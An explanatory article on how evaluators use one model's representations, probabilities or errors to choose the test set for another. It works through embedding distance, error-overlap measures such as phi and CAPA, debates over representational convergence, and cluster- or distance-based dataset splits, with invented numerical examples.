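# Using one model's representations to define the test distribution for another

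## What it means for one model to choose another model's test

People evaluate a machine-learning model by running it on inputs whose correct answers they know and counting its mistakes. The score depends on the model and on the inputs in the test. Evaluators often use a second model to choose those inputs.

Suppose a team has built an image classifier and wants to know how accurate it is on unusual pictures. The team has a million unlabelled photographs, too many to look through, and can afford to have people label a thousand. It runs all the photographs through an encoder, a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers, and compares each list with the lists for the classifier's training pictures. The thousand photographs whose lists are farthest from those of any training picture become the test. If the classifier gets 900 right, the team reports 90% accuracy on unusual inputs.

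The encoder here is the selecting model, the classifier is the tested model, and the million photographs are the pool. "Unusual" now means only that a photograph is far from ordinary ones by the encoder's numbers. A photograph that any person would find odd stays out of the test if the encoder places it near ordinary ones.

### Embeddings, similarity and clusters

The technical name for such a list of numbers is an embedding. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, build simple ones by counting how often a word occurs near "pie", "data" and "computer" in Wikipedia. "Cherry" gets [442, 8, 2], "digital" gets [5, 1683, 1670] and "information" gets [5, 3982, 3325]. To compare two embeddings a and b, they take the cosine of the angle between them:

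cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by the length of each list (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), because otherwise common words, which have large counts, would look similar to everything. The result is 1 for lists that point the same way, 0 for lists at right angles, and −1 for lists that point in opposite directions. "Information" and "digital" score 0.996, while "information" and "cherry" score 0.018.

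Modern encoders learn their numbers instead of counting. A learned word embedding typically has 50 to 1,000 entries, which no longer have a clear interpretation. For images, evaluators usually take the activations of a late layer in a trained network. Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, note that images that look alike or show similar things tend to lie close together in the space of these activations, whatever their labels. It is easy to see that the word counts [442, 8, 2] leave out the colour of cherries, but nobody can tell what a learned embedding leaves out by reading it.

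"Most unusual" needs one more formula. *Foundation Model-Enabled Efficient Data Sampling (FEEDS)* (2026), a method for deciding which cancer scans to label for training, scores each unlabelled scan j as

d_j = 1 − max_i cos(z_j, z_i)

where z stands for an embedding and i runs over the scans that already have labels. In words: find the most similar known item and subtract that similarity from one. If "information" were the only known word, "digital" would score 0.004 and "cherry" 0.982, so "cherry" would win. The same ranking can just as well pick a test.

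Evaluators also sort embeddings into groups, most often with k-means. EPFL's course page *k-means* describes the algorithm, which places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. No step increases the total squared distance between points and their centres, so the algorithm converges, though possibly to a local minimum. Different starting centres can produce different clusters, and Nguyen and Kornblith observed that retraining the encoder can too.

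Clusters are still useful. Nguyen and Kornblith describe a case where researchers ran k-means on the embeddings of chest X-rays and found a large cluster of patients with chest drains among the images labelled as collapsed lung. Doctors insert a drain to treat the condition, so a model that only detects drains would score well on those images but have no diagnostic value.

### Training, test and deployment distributions

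A distribution describes how often each kind of input, with its correct answer, occurs. The training distribution covers the data a model learned from, the test distribution covers the data its evaluators use, and the deployment distribution covers the data it receives in real use. When an evaluator splits one dataset at random into a training part and a test part, both parts follow the same distribution. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) use the term "distribution shift" for cases where the training and test distributions differ, as when a model that learned from photographs has to recognise paintings, or a recommender system built on American users' data serves other countries. They point out that a shifted test set is much harder to design than a random one, because the evaluator has to decide which shift to create and how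 to describe it.

*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) defines the shift as a change between the training data and the "test/deployment distribution", as if test and deployment were the same. The farthest thousand of the million photographs were chosen to differ from the training data, but they probably also differ from what users will send, so the 90% is accuracy on a distribution that the encoder created.

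A shift can introduce a new kind of input or present a familiar kind in a new style. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as separate axes. A driving system faces semantic shift when it encounters a bicycle but has no bicycle category, and covariate shift when it drives at night among objects it knows. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines covariate shift formally as a change in the distribution of inputs, P_tr(x) ≠ P_te(x), while the correct label for any given input stays the same, P_tr(y|x) = P_te(y|x). Under semantic shift, the training and test categories do not overlap.

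A classifier does well on a car at night by labeling it correctly. The bicycle doesn't belong to any of its classes, so the best it can do is signal that the input is unfamiliar. An encoder's distance is a single number that doesn't distinguish the two cases, so the farthest thousand photographs may include both, and a single accuracy figure for the mixture is hard to interpret.

### Why evaluators use models for this

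The simplest reason to have a model choose the test data is that there is too much for people to review. Nguyen and Kornblith estimate that looking at every image in JFT-4B, a collection for training image models, would take more than a lifetime at one second each. Driving logs run to petabytes, according to *SMc2f* (2026), and most of the footage shows routine events such as waiting at a traffic light. Waymo's researchers searched logs covering millions of miles to find the rare scenes for *WOD-E2E* (2025), using both hand-written rules and language models that accept images.

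Labels are the other large expense. For *E-Waste-Bench*, Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gathered about 762,000 images for a dataset of retired data-centre hardware. Human annotators labelled just under 10,000, all for the test set, and models labelled the training images. Model labels also affected which images the humans labelled. Lobandi and colleagues balanced the sample by model-assigned category, and took up to a quarter of each category from images whose model labels conflicted with each other or with the image's source.

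When labels are scarce, an estimate from a random sample of the pool is right on average but varies a lot from draw to draw. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) starts from this problem. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) use a low-compute surrogate model to predict where the tested model's errors will be largest, and draw those inputs with higher probability. They then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling, so that an input with twice the usual chance of selection counts for roughly half as much. This works because every input has some chance of selection, so a poor surrogate makes the estimate noisier without biasing it. The farthest-thousand rule gives the other 999,000 photographs no chance of selection, so weighting can't correct for leaving them out.

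Random splits also scatter copies of the same picture across training and test sets. Online shops reuse each other's product photographs with a new watermark or crop, and Lobandi and colleagues calculate that a random split of their images would leave 75% of test images with a near-copy in training. This is an extreme case; *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) puts the overlap at between 1.5% and 2% for ImageNet and up to 3% for COCO, both standard image collections. Copies don't always inflate the score by much. Lobandi and colleagues saw almost no inflation when humans had labelled the test images, and more when models had. They use a simple 64-bit fingerprint of each image to keep copies on the same side of the split. An embedding can also group two different photographs of the same object.

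Finally, old tests become less useful for comparing the best models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone has reached. They measure saturation as exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The result approaches 1 as the gap vanishes. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or above, which they class as high or very high saturation. Sometimes this means that models have mastered the task. When it doesn't, one remedy Akhtar and colleagues suggest is to use harder examples, and a quick way to find them is to run a model and keep the examples it gets wrong.

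### The ways a model can define a test

In the opening case the selecting model supplies a location for each input. It can supply other things, and evaluators use at least six.

- Where an input lies in the embedding space. The evaluator takes the farthest inputs, holds out a whole cluster, or samples evenly across clusters.
- How probable the model finds an input. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and the evaluator can reserve the improbable texts for the test.
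- Whether the model answers correctly. In adversarial filtering the evaluator removes the items that a chosen model answers with ease. A gentler version uses the records of many earlier models: *Scales++* (2025) describes methods that represent each test item by the scores those models got on it, cluster the items, and keep a small subset.
- Whether a novelty detector flags the input. The detector computes a score s(x) and reports x as unfamiliar when the score falls below a threshold τ. The evaluator may test flagged inputs separately, or excuse the tested model from answering them.
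- What the model writes. Here there need not be a pool at all, since the model produces the questions or images itself.
- How the model grades. The inputs may come from anywhere, but a model acting as judge decides which answers count as correct. If a model grades or writes its own test, any advantage it gains from doing so is its self-bias.

The boundaries of this category are loose, because the model that selects the tests can also be the model being tested. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018) proposed choosing test inputs by how far their activations in a network are from those of its training data. *MetaSel* (2025) lists three versions of this measure, all of which use the tested network to select its own tests. The versions use ordinary distance, an estimated likelihood, and the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for training data that spread more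 widely in some directions than in others.

One benchmark can also combine several procedures. In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected rare scenes from about 200,000 driving images. A language model extracted elements, such as geese or a police officer, from written annotations of each scene. Each element e received a rarity of log((N + α)/(n_e + α)), where N is the number of images, n_e is the number containing e, and α is a smoothing constant. They added up the rarities in each image, with a correction for long lists of objects, and kept the top 1.25%, about 2,500 images. Another model then wrote new descriptions of these images, people corrected the descriptions and cut the set to 1,000, and a language model grades the answers. An object missing from the original annotations adds nothing to an image's rarity, however unusual the object is.

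### What can go wrong

A model cannot deliberately select test examples for a difference it does not represent. For example, if an encoder gives a cracked circuit board the same embedding as an intact one, any rule that uses only embeddings must treat the two alike, whether it relies on neighbours, clusters or distance from the training data. If intact boards lie close to the training data, the farthest-thousand rule will select neither.

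The encoder then has a blind spot: it doesn't represent or use a difference that matters for the task. If the tested model has the same blind spot, it will classify cracked boards as sound, the test will contain too few of them to reveal the failure, and the failure will show up in use. If the tested model does detect cracks, the omission does little harm, because the test has only left out cases that the model would have passed. The harm therefore depends on how much the two models' blind spots overlap, and models that learned from similar data in similar ways could easily share them.

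One answer comes from *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), which advises choosing an embedding that captures the kind of variation of interest, since one built to capture writing style cannot register differences in meaning. This advice helps with differences that the evaluator has already thought of, but less with the others, which are a large part of the reason to search a million photographs with a model. However, the chest drains show that an encoder can reveal a difference that the labels never recorded. They also show why even a network used to select its own test may expose some of its weaknesses, because its activations can contain a difference that doesn't affect its final answer.

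When people review only the test items a model has selected, they can remove bad choices but can't recover items it wrongly left out. In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rate the difficulty of driving clips from 1 to 10, using the front camera's video. Human experts reviewed the clips rated 5 or higher and confirmed about 82% of them, but a difficult clip that Gemini rated below 5 never reached them. A hazard that only a side camera recorded could raise the rating only if it affected the view ahead, for instance by making the car brake. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also one of the models tested, and the test is most likely to lack situations whose difficulty Gemini fails to recognise. A model used as a judge can fail in much the same way, by passing answers whose errors it doesn't detect and so giving undeserved marks to a tested model prone to those errors.

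Selecting the examples a model gets wrong biases the test in the opposite direction. Suppose an evaluator keeps the photographs that some model misclassifies, and that model misses cracks. Cracked boards will then be overrepresented in the test. A tested model that also misses cracks will score worse than it would on the whole pool, while a model with equally serious but different weaknesses will look better by comparison. The test exposes the shared weakness, but the ranking partly measures how much each model differs from the one used to select the photographs.

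## Choosing the selecting model and measuring how far its errors overlap

How much either distortion matters depends on which two models the evaluator pairs. Two small calculations with invented numbers illustrate how.

### Selecting on embeddings

Take a pool of circuit-board photographs, and let B be a property that matters for the task, such as a crack. B occurs in 5% of the pool. Assume that B is statistically independent of the embedding z, so that cracked boards make up 5% of the photographs in every region of the embedding space:

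P(B | z) = 0.05 for every z

An evaluator now picks a test with a rule that uses only the embeddings. Each selected photograph still has a 5% chance of showing a crack, because the embedding carries no information about cracks and nothing else influenced the choice. The expected share of B in the test is the average of P(B | z) over the selected embeddings, which is 0.05 because every value is 0.05. The actual share varies a little by chance, so a test of 1,000 photographs would contain about 50 cracked boards, usually between 36 and 64.

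Suppose the tested model errs on 40% of cracked boards and on 10% of the rest, wherever they lie in the embedding space. If cracked boards make up a share s of its inputs, its error rate is

0.40s + 0.10(1 − s) = 0.10 + 0.30s

which comes to about 11.5% on the test. If 30% of the boards in deployment have cracks, perhaps because customers mostly photograph boards that have stopped working, the error rate there is 19%. Changing the rule or selecting ten times as many photographs leaves the reading at about 11.5%. So does a random sample. On cracks, then, the selected test is no worse than a random one, but an evaluator who built it to be hard may well take 11.5% for a pessimistic figure.

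Real embeddings are rarely independent of anything. Even an encoder that doesn't represent cracks may represent something correlated with them, such as the repair bench where people tend to photograph broken boards. Selection can then raise the share of cracks, but never above the highest value of P(B | z). If that probability ranges from 3% to 8% across the embedding space, the test result will be between 10.9% and 12.4%, still far below 19%.

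The assumption that error rates are the same everywhere usually fails too, since inputs far from the training data tend to be harder. The test result will then be higher than 11.5% because of that distance, not because of cracks.

### Selecting on errors

For example, a selecting model might fail 100 of 1,000 labelled items, and two tested models, X and Y, might also fail 100 each. X shares 60 of its failures with the selecting model, and Y shares 20. If failures were independent, each tested model would share about 10 with the selecting model.

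Models X and Y are both 90% accurate on the whole set of 1,000 items. If the evaluator keeps only the 100 items that the selecting model fails, X has an error rate of 60% and Y of 20%. On the other 900 items, X does better than Y, failing 40 (4.4%) while Y fails 80 (8.9%).

The phi coefficient, φ, measures this overlap. It is the ordinary correlation between two lists of zeros and ones that record which items each model failed. With N items, n₁ and n₂ failures, and n₁₂ items that both models fail,

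φ = (N·n₁₂ − n₁·n₂) / √(n₁(N − n₁) · n₂(N − n₂))

For X and the selecting model this is (60,000 − 10,000) / 90,000 = 0.56, and for Y it is 0.11. When the selecting and tested models have the same overall error rate e, rearranging the formula gives

error rate on the selected items = e + φ(1 − e)

so between equally accurate models, the test score is a reading of φ and nothing else. A better model can even lose. One that fails only 80 of the 1,000 items, 50 of them shared, would score 50% error on the selected items and rank far below Y.

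### Measures of overlap

To estimate φ, an evaluator needs a labelled random sample of the pool. The selecting model fails every selected item, so computing φ on those items alone would mean dividing by zero. Even if two models err independently, the estimated φ will typically differ from zero by about 1/√N, which is 0.03 for 1,000 items and 0.1 for 100. Y's 0.11 would therefore be hard to distinguish from zero with only 100 items. If the selecting model is an encoder, it has no errors to compare until the evaluator trains a classifier on its embeddings, and a linear classifier is enough.

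φ also has a ceiling when accuracies differ. If the selecting model fails 100 of 1,000 items and the tested model fails 10, all among those 100, φ is only 0.30 even though the tested model has no failure of its own. It is worth reporting the shared fraction of the tested model's failures alongside φ.

φ also ignores which wrong answer each model gives. One remedy is to measure how often the models choose the same wrong option on questions they both get wrong. This measure ignores how many such questions there are, and it is always 100% in a task with two options.

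Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that combines both kinds of information, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement or CAPA. It is meant for multiple-choice questions. Imagine that each model draws its answer at random according to the probabilities it gives the options. The observed agreement, c_obs, is the chance that the two draws match, averaged over all questions. The expected agreement, c_exp, is the same quantity for two independent models that put the same average probabilities p̄₁ and p̄₂ on the right answer and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. With m options per question,

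c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂)/(m − 1)

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A score of 0 means the models agree as much as independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. If a model's probabilities are unavailable, the evaluator can assign probability 1 to the option the model chose.

The table applies four measures to X and Y, with the added assumptions that each question has four options and that models pick the same wrong option on half of their shared failures.

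| Measure | X | Y | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right or both wrong | 0.92 | 0.84 | Agreement due to accuracy alone; which wrong answer; confidence |
| φ | 0.56 | 0.11 | Which wrong answer; confidence |
| Same answer when both are wrong | 0.50 | 0.50 | How often both are wrong; confidence |
| CAPA | 0.41 | 0.09 | How hard each question is |

Raw agreement makes X and Y look nearly alike, since any two models with 90% accuracy agree most of the time. Agreement on wrong answers doesn't separate them either. CAPA does separate them, but it oddly gives a score of 0 to two identical copies of a model that assigns 50% to each of two options on every question, because their random draws match no more often than independent ones. None of the four measures accounts for some questions being harder for every model, which is the main point of dispute.

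### How much the errors of language models overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models, using their existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards to compute how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average rate was 0.42, whereas random choice among the wrong options would give 0.13. On Stanford's HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 0.60, compared with 0.33 by chance. Nearly every pair exceeded the chance rate.

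Kim and colleagues then ran a regression to see which pairs of models agreed most. On Hugging Face's questions, a shared developer was associated with 0.07 more agreement and a shared base architecture with 0.08 more. On HELM's questions, a shared developer was associated with only 0.02 more, and accuracy mattered more. The HELM coefficients imply agreement of about 0.74 for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, compared with 0.60 for an average pair. Agreement can also be very high between models from different developers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

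Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its band from different developers. On both benchmarks, mistakes coincided more among more accurate models. An evaluator who uses the best available model as the selecting model is therefore likely to get errors that overlap heavily with those of the strongest tested models. Overlap also affects grading. Across nine judges and 39 graded models, judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

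Neither study's measure adjusts for how hard each question is. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, asked how much of the overlap remains once difficulty is taken out. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, which gives each model j an ability θ_j and each item i a difficulty parameter d_i and a weight a_i:

P(model j is right on item i) = Φ(a_i·θ_j + d_i)

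where Φ turns any number into a probability. They subtracted these predicted probabilities from the actual results and correlated what was left. On data from the same two leaderboards, most of the correlation shrank, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

This refutation is weaker than it looks, because the difficulties are estimated from the same models' answers. If every model in the data shares a weakness, the method counts the questions that expose it as hard. Jo and colleagues showed this by fitting the method to OpenAI's models alone. Those models seemed almost unrelated, and the correlation appeared only as they added models from other companies. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. In the Hugging Face data, they found two clusters of models that matched developers and model families more closely than subject matter.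 They concluded that some of the excess agreement there is real, but could not tell whether the same is true for HELM.

Whether to adjust the overlap for difficulty depends on the purpose of the test. When a test is built from one model's errors, questions that are hard for every model lower all the scores but barely change the ranking. The overlap that remains after adjusting for difficulty distorts the ranking, because it differs between the tested models. Raw φ is safer for finding hidden weaknesses, because the worst case is a weakness that all models share, and the adjustment subtracts it as difficulty.

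Overlap also appears in tasks without answer options. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured the size and direction of 15 small models' errors on rough numerical estimates. Their errors on the same items correlated at 0.83 on average, or about 0.65 with methods that limit the influence of extreme items. Errors were not distinguishably more alike between models from the same family than between other models. Mistakes in the answer key could produce such a pattern, but removing the 5.5% of items with suspect answers changed the average error per item by only about 5%.

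### Whether separately trained models represent inputs alike

A test built on embeddings depends on what a model computes before it produces the outputs in which errors appear. If independently trained encoders all learned similar embeddings, replacing one with another would hardly change the test.

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a common model of reality, regardless of architecture, training data, or whether they learned from images or text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each one, they found the picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and the caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, then counted how many the two lists shared. The overlap was greater for more capable language models. *Representation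 Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but notes that there is no consensus on what the models converge to.

Others doubt that the measurements show so much. Another common measure, centred kernel alignment or CKA, compares two models' complete tables of pairwise similarities between inputs, much as a cosine compares two embeddings. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that size alone inflates it. Embeddings with more entries look more alike by chance, and a deeper network offers more layers from which to report the best match. To correct for both, they shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times, found the score τ that shuffled data rarely exceeded, and rescaled the real score s (which has a maximum of 1) to

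s_cal = max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

This correction reduced the correlation between the language models' ability and their CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, without agreeing on the distances between them.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) also questioned comparing models by their nearest neighbours. A picture's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 are the closest 1%, and often share only its general category. When the search covered 15 million pictures instead, the overlap between vision and language models' neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The two kinds of model agree on broad categories but differ on detail. With so many candidates, a vision model may match a car to others in the same pose, while a language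 model matches its caption to others that mention the same make.

In the newest reply, *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that these studies disagree partly because some use stricter criteria than others. Comparing ten neighbours is a finer test in a larger collection, so some of the fall in overlap is expected, and overlap stays nearly stable if the number of neighbours grows with the collection. They also attribute the loss of the CKA trend partly to the correction, which is applied to the maximum over layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction. They consider it an open question whether whole representations converge. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise warns that CKA and neighbour overlap compare different things, as well as working at different scales.

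Most of this dispute is about whether image encoders agree with text encoders. An evaluator who tests an image classifier usually selects with an image encoder, and Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between image models stayed high and stable even in large collections. The sceptical results therefore give little reason to expect the two models' errors to differ in this usual case. They do suggest that a caption encoder would arrange the photographs differently in detail.

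*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that two representations can have the same structure on one distribution of inputs and differ on another. A high similarity score between two encoders on everyday photographs therefore doesn't establish that they would select the same unusual photographs.

Similar representations don't guarantee similar errors either. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models on 800 problems from mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. CKA was 0.90 on problems that at most four of 14 models solved and 0.83 on those that at least ten solved, which fits the idea of a shared failure to represent something. In mathematics, however, pairs of models that gave different answers had higher CKA than pairs that gave the same answer, and similarity fell from 0.88 in layers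 before the models settled on an answer to 0.27 in later ones. In a control, networks with random weights scored higher than trained networks, 0.86 against 0.61, so much of the measured similarity may come from architecture. CKA is a poor guide to which selecting model will share the tested model's mistakes, whereas φ, computed on a labelled sample, measures that overlap directly.

### What each choice of selecting model buys

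Using another developer's model is the easiest change, but it seems to reduce the overlap in errors only slightly. In Kim and colleagues' regressions, sharing a developer accounts for 0.02 to 0.07 of an excess agreement of nearly 0.3. A less accurate selecting model's errors would probably overlap less with those of a strong tested model, but many of them would be on items that are easy for the tested model.

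Evidence is mixed on whether choosing a model with a different architecture reduces error overlap. A different architecture was associated with lower agreement in the same regressions, but Goel and colleagues found that even Mamba, a design quite unlike the usual transformer, may not make errors much more diverse. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examines classifiers that grade answers by returning probabilities instead of text. When one of these, Jev, was confidently wrong, ordinary language models gave the same verdict 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. For Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%, though the Decider is itself a modified language model.

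Changing the training data or the training objective has better support, at least for representations. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks and controlled how much training data each pair shared. Sharing more data made the representations more alike in nearly all the image and text models they tried. To separate the effect of the task, they made images that each contained a coloured shape and a digit, so that one network could learn to name the shape and the other the digit from the same images. The representations were more similar when the two networks' labels covered more of the same attributes, and overlap in both data and task had the strongest effect. Li and colleagues measured representations rather than errors, so the benefit for a test is plausible but unmeasured.

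An evaluator can also choose the selecting model's training objective to target a known concern. For example, in an encoder trained to detect surface damage, P(B | z) would vary widely across the embedding space, and selection could raise the share of cracks. Using a different data source is less certain to help. It may supply examples that the tested model never saw, but large web datasets overlap heavily, even between developers.

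The most distant option is a selector that isn't a neural network, such as word counts, a simple image fingerprint, a random forest, or records of the camera, the date and the repair history. There is little direct evidence on these as selectors. In the closest experiment, Jo and colleagues trained 40 random forests, two logistic regressions and 15 small neural networks to predict whether a person earns over $50,000. The forests seemed to err independently when compared only with each other, but comparing them with the other kinds of model revealed the errors they shared. This suggests that the kind of model matters, at least for census tables, where forests are competitive. On photographs, simple methods miss much that neural networks detect.

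The independence argument applies to these selectors as well. If cracks are equally common whatever the camera and the date, no rule based on camera and date will find more of them than random sampling would. But a person can read such a rule, unlike a learned embedding, and see that cracks aren't among its criteria.

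## Splitting a dataset by embedding distance or by likelihood

A team with a labelled dataset can make a shifted test set without collecting new data, by choosing which examples go into training and which into the test. Such a split changes more than the farthest-thousand rule does, because it also removes the test examples from the training data. The tested model then has to handle kinds of input that were rare or absent in training.

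In the circuit board example, 500 of the 10,000 photographs show cracked boards, and the embeddings carry no information about cracks. If the team uses these embeddings to choose 1,000 photographs for the test, about 50 of them will show cracked boards, and the tested model will still train on about 450 others. The split therefore can't test how the model handles damage it has never seen.

Between 2021 and 2023, three research groups published procedures that split a dataset based on its inputs, without checking whether any model answers them correctly. Each group also examined whether its splits depended on the model used to make them, but compared only a few models, most of them closely related.

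### Holding out clusters of hidden representations

Hate-speech classifiers tend to rely on slurs and other keywords, and testing on a random split does little to reveal this. In *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023) looked for a harder split. They used 22,317 Reddit comments, labelled as hate or not, and HateXplain, a set of 20,148 Twitter and Gab posts labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. They set aside 10% of each dataset as independent test data and split the rest as follows.

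1. Fine-tune a language model on the task, which means continuing its training on the labelled posts.
2. Run every post through the model and keep its last hidden representation, the list of numbers from which the model computes its answer. In the most stable version, a narrow extra layer first compresses this list to 50 numbers.
3. Group the representations with k-means.
4. Assign whole clusters to the training part or the test, so that the test holds 10% of the posts and both parts have the same mix of labels.
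5. Train a model on the training part and evaluate it on the test.

The equal mix of labels matters because a change in the share of hateful posts could move the score on its own.

They wrote two algorithms for step 4. SUBSET-SUM-SPLIT searches for clusters whose label counts add up to the target. If the test set needs 200 hateful posts and 600 others, it might combine a cluster of 150 hateful posts and 200 others with a cluster of 50 and 400. The algorithm tries every number of clusters from 3 to 50, keeps the closest match, and fills any remaining places from another randomly chosen cluster. The chosen clusters can lie anywhere in the embedding space.

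CLOSEST-SPLIT holds out a single connected region instead. It starts with the cluster whose centre is farthest from all the others by cosine similarity, or the next farthest if that one is too big for the test set. It then adds neighbouring clusters as long as they fit, and fills the remaining places with individual posts close to the centres of those clusters.

Züfle and colleagues scored the models by F1, which combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model flags. On random splits of the Reddit data, all four models reached an F1 of about 82% for the hate class. On CLOSEST-SPLIT, the scores were mostly between 0 and 25%. On HateXplain, the average F1 over the three classes was 60% to 66% on random splits and fell by around 36 points on CLOSEST-SPLIT, to the level of random guessing or lower. Scores could fall below chance because some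 models stopped predicting one of the classes. SUBSET-SUM-SPLIT lowered the scores less, and its results varied a lot with the clustering's random initialization.

For HateXplain, models trained on the CLOSEST-SPLIT training part did about as well on the independent test data as models trained on a random split. They had learned the task as it appears in ordinary posts and failed only in the region that the split held out. So, at least for this dataset, the large collapse did not happen because the training part was too poor to learn from.

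The fine-tuning in step 1 was essential for making the splits hard. A fine-tuned representation carries information about the labels, so although the algorithm never checks whether a prediction is correct, it probably comes closer to selecting examples the model gets wrong than it appears to. In a plot of one split made with the model RoBERTa, the held-out posts lay between the normal region and the hateful one, where a classifier is likely to be least certain. F1 on these posts was 47% for hateful posts, 38% for normal ones and 12% for offensive ones. If human annotators would also disagree about many of these posts, doubtful labels account for part of the drop in F1.

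Züfle and colleagues also looked for a simple explanation of why the held-out posts were hard. On HateXplain, scores fell further when the test part shared fewer words with the training part (a correlation of −0.51). On Reddit, word overlap had no significant effect, and the best predictor was the number of hate-keyword categories that were scarce in the training part (0.47). Correlations of this size account for only about a quarter of the variation, so developers can learn from the split that a classifier has a weakness without learning what the weakness is.

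Finally, they tested each model on the HateXplain splits made with the other models. A split made with one model was also hard for the rest, though slightly less so than for the model used to make it. They concluded that evaluators need to run the procedure only once to compare several models. They recommended the splits for research but not for estimating performance in use, which the splits probably understate.

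### Moving whole classes to increase the distance

An evaluator may want several splits of increasing difficulty instead of a single hard one. Milbich, Sinha and colleagues (2021) built ooDML, a benchmark with such splits, in *Characterizing Generalization under Out-Of-Distribution Shifts in Deep Metric Learning*. In deep metric learning, a network learns to place images of the same class close together, so that it can later match pictures of classes it has never seen. The test classes are always new, but researchers had been using one fixed split per dataset. For datasets of 200 kinds of bird and 196 kinds of car, the test classes were the second half in alphabetical order.

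To find out how different the two halves really were, Milbich and colleagues used the Fréchet distance. An encoder first turns every image into an embedding. For each set of images one then computes the mean embedding μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the entries vary and how they vary together. The distance is

d(X₁, X₂) = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With only one number per image, this reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. Two sets with means 2 and 5 and standard deviations 1 and 3 are 9 + 4 = 13 apart. The formula treats each set as a bell-shaped cloud. Any two sets with the same mean and covariance have distance zero, however different their images are in other ways.

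For cars, the standard split had a distance of 8.59, compared with 2.33 when training and test images were drawn at random from the same classes. Measured with this encoder, the new classes hardly changed the distribution. For birds, the distances were 52.62 and 4.87. On a third dataset, of products from online shops, the easiest split in the benchmark had a distance of only 3.4.

To make harder splits, Milbich and colleagues exchanged whole classes between the two sides. They gave each training class C the score

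|μ_C − μ_train| − |μ_C − μ_test|

which is highest for a class that lies far from the average of its own side and near the average of the other. They moved that class to the test, moved the corresponding test class to training, and repeated this until the distance stopped growing. After that they deleted the classes nearest to the opposite side, while keeping at least half of the data. The distances in the finished benchmark run from 19.2 to 173.9 for birds, from 8.6 to 123.0 for cars and from 3.4 to 235.1 for products.

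Every method tested got worse at matching images as the distance grew. The methods mostly kept their ranking for birds and cars, but on the products, the well-known methods ArcFace and ProxyAnchor fell behind the others at large distances. For birds and cars, showing a network two or five images of each test class recovered some of the lost performance, and helped more at larger distances.

Later work on other data also connects distance with difficulty. *TabMF* (2026) compares the distance between training and test data with the published drop in accuracy on nine tabular prediction tasks. The rank correlation was 0.93 and 0.92 for its own two encoders and 0.85 for the best alternative, though nine tasks are too few to say which encoder is better. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports that leaving a subgroup out of the training data lowers a model's accuracy more when that subgroup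 is more separated in a pre-trained model's representations.

Despite that finding, a model may still perform poorly on subgroups with little separation. For example, a classifier that can't detect cracks may misclassify 40% of cracked boards whether or not its training data included any, because it learns nothing from them.

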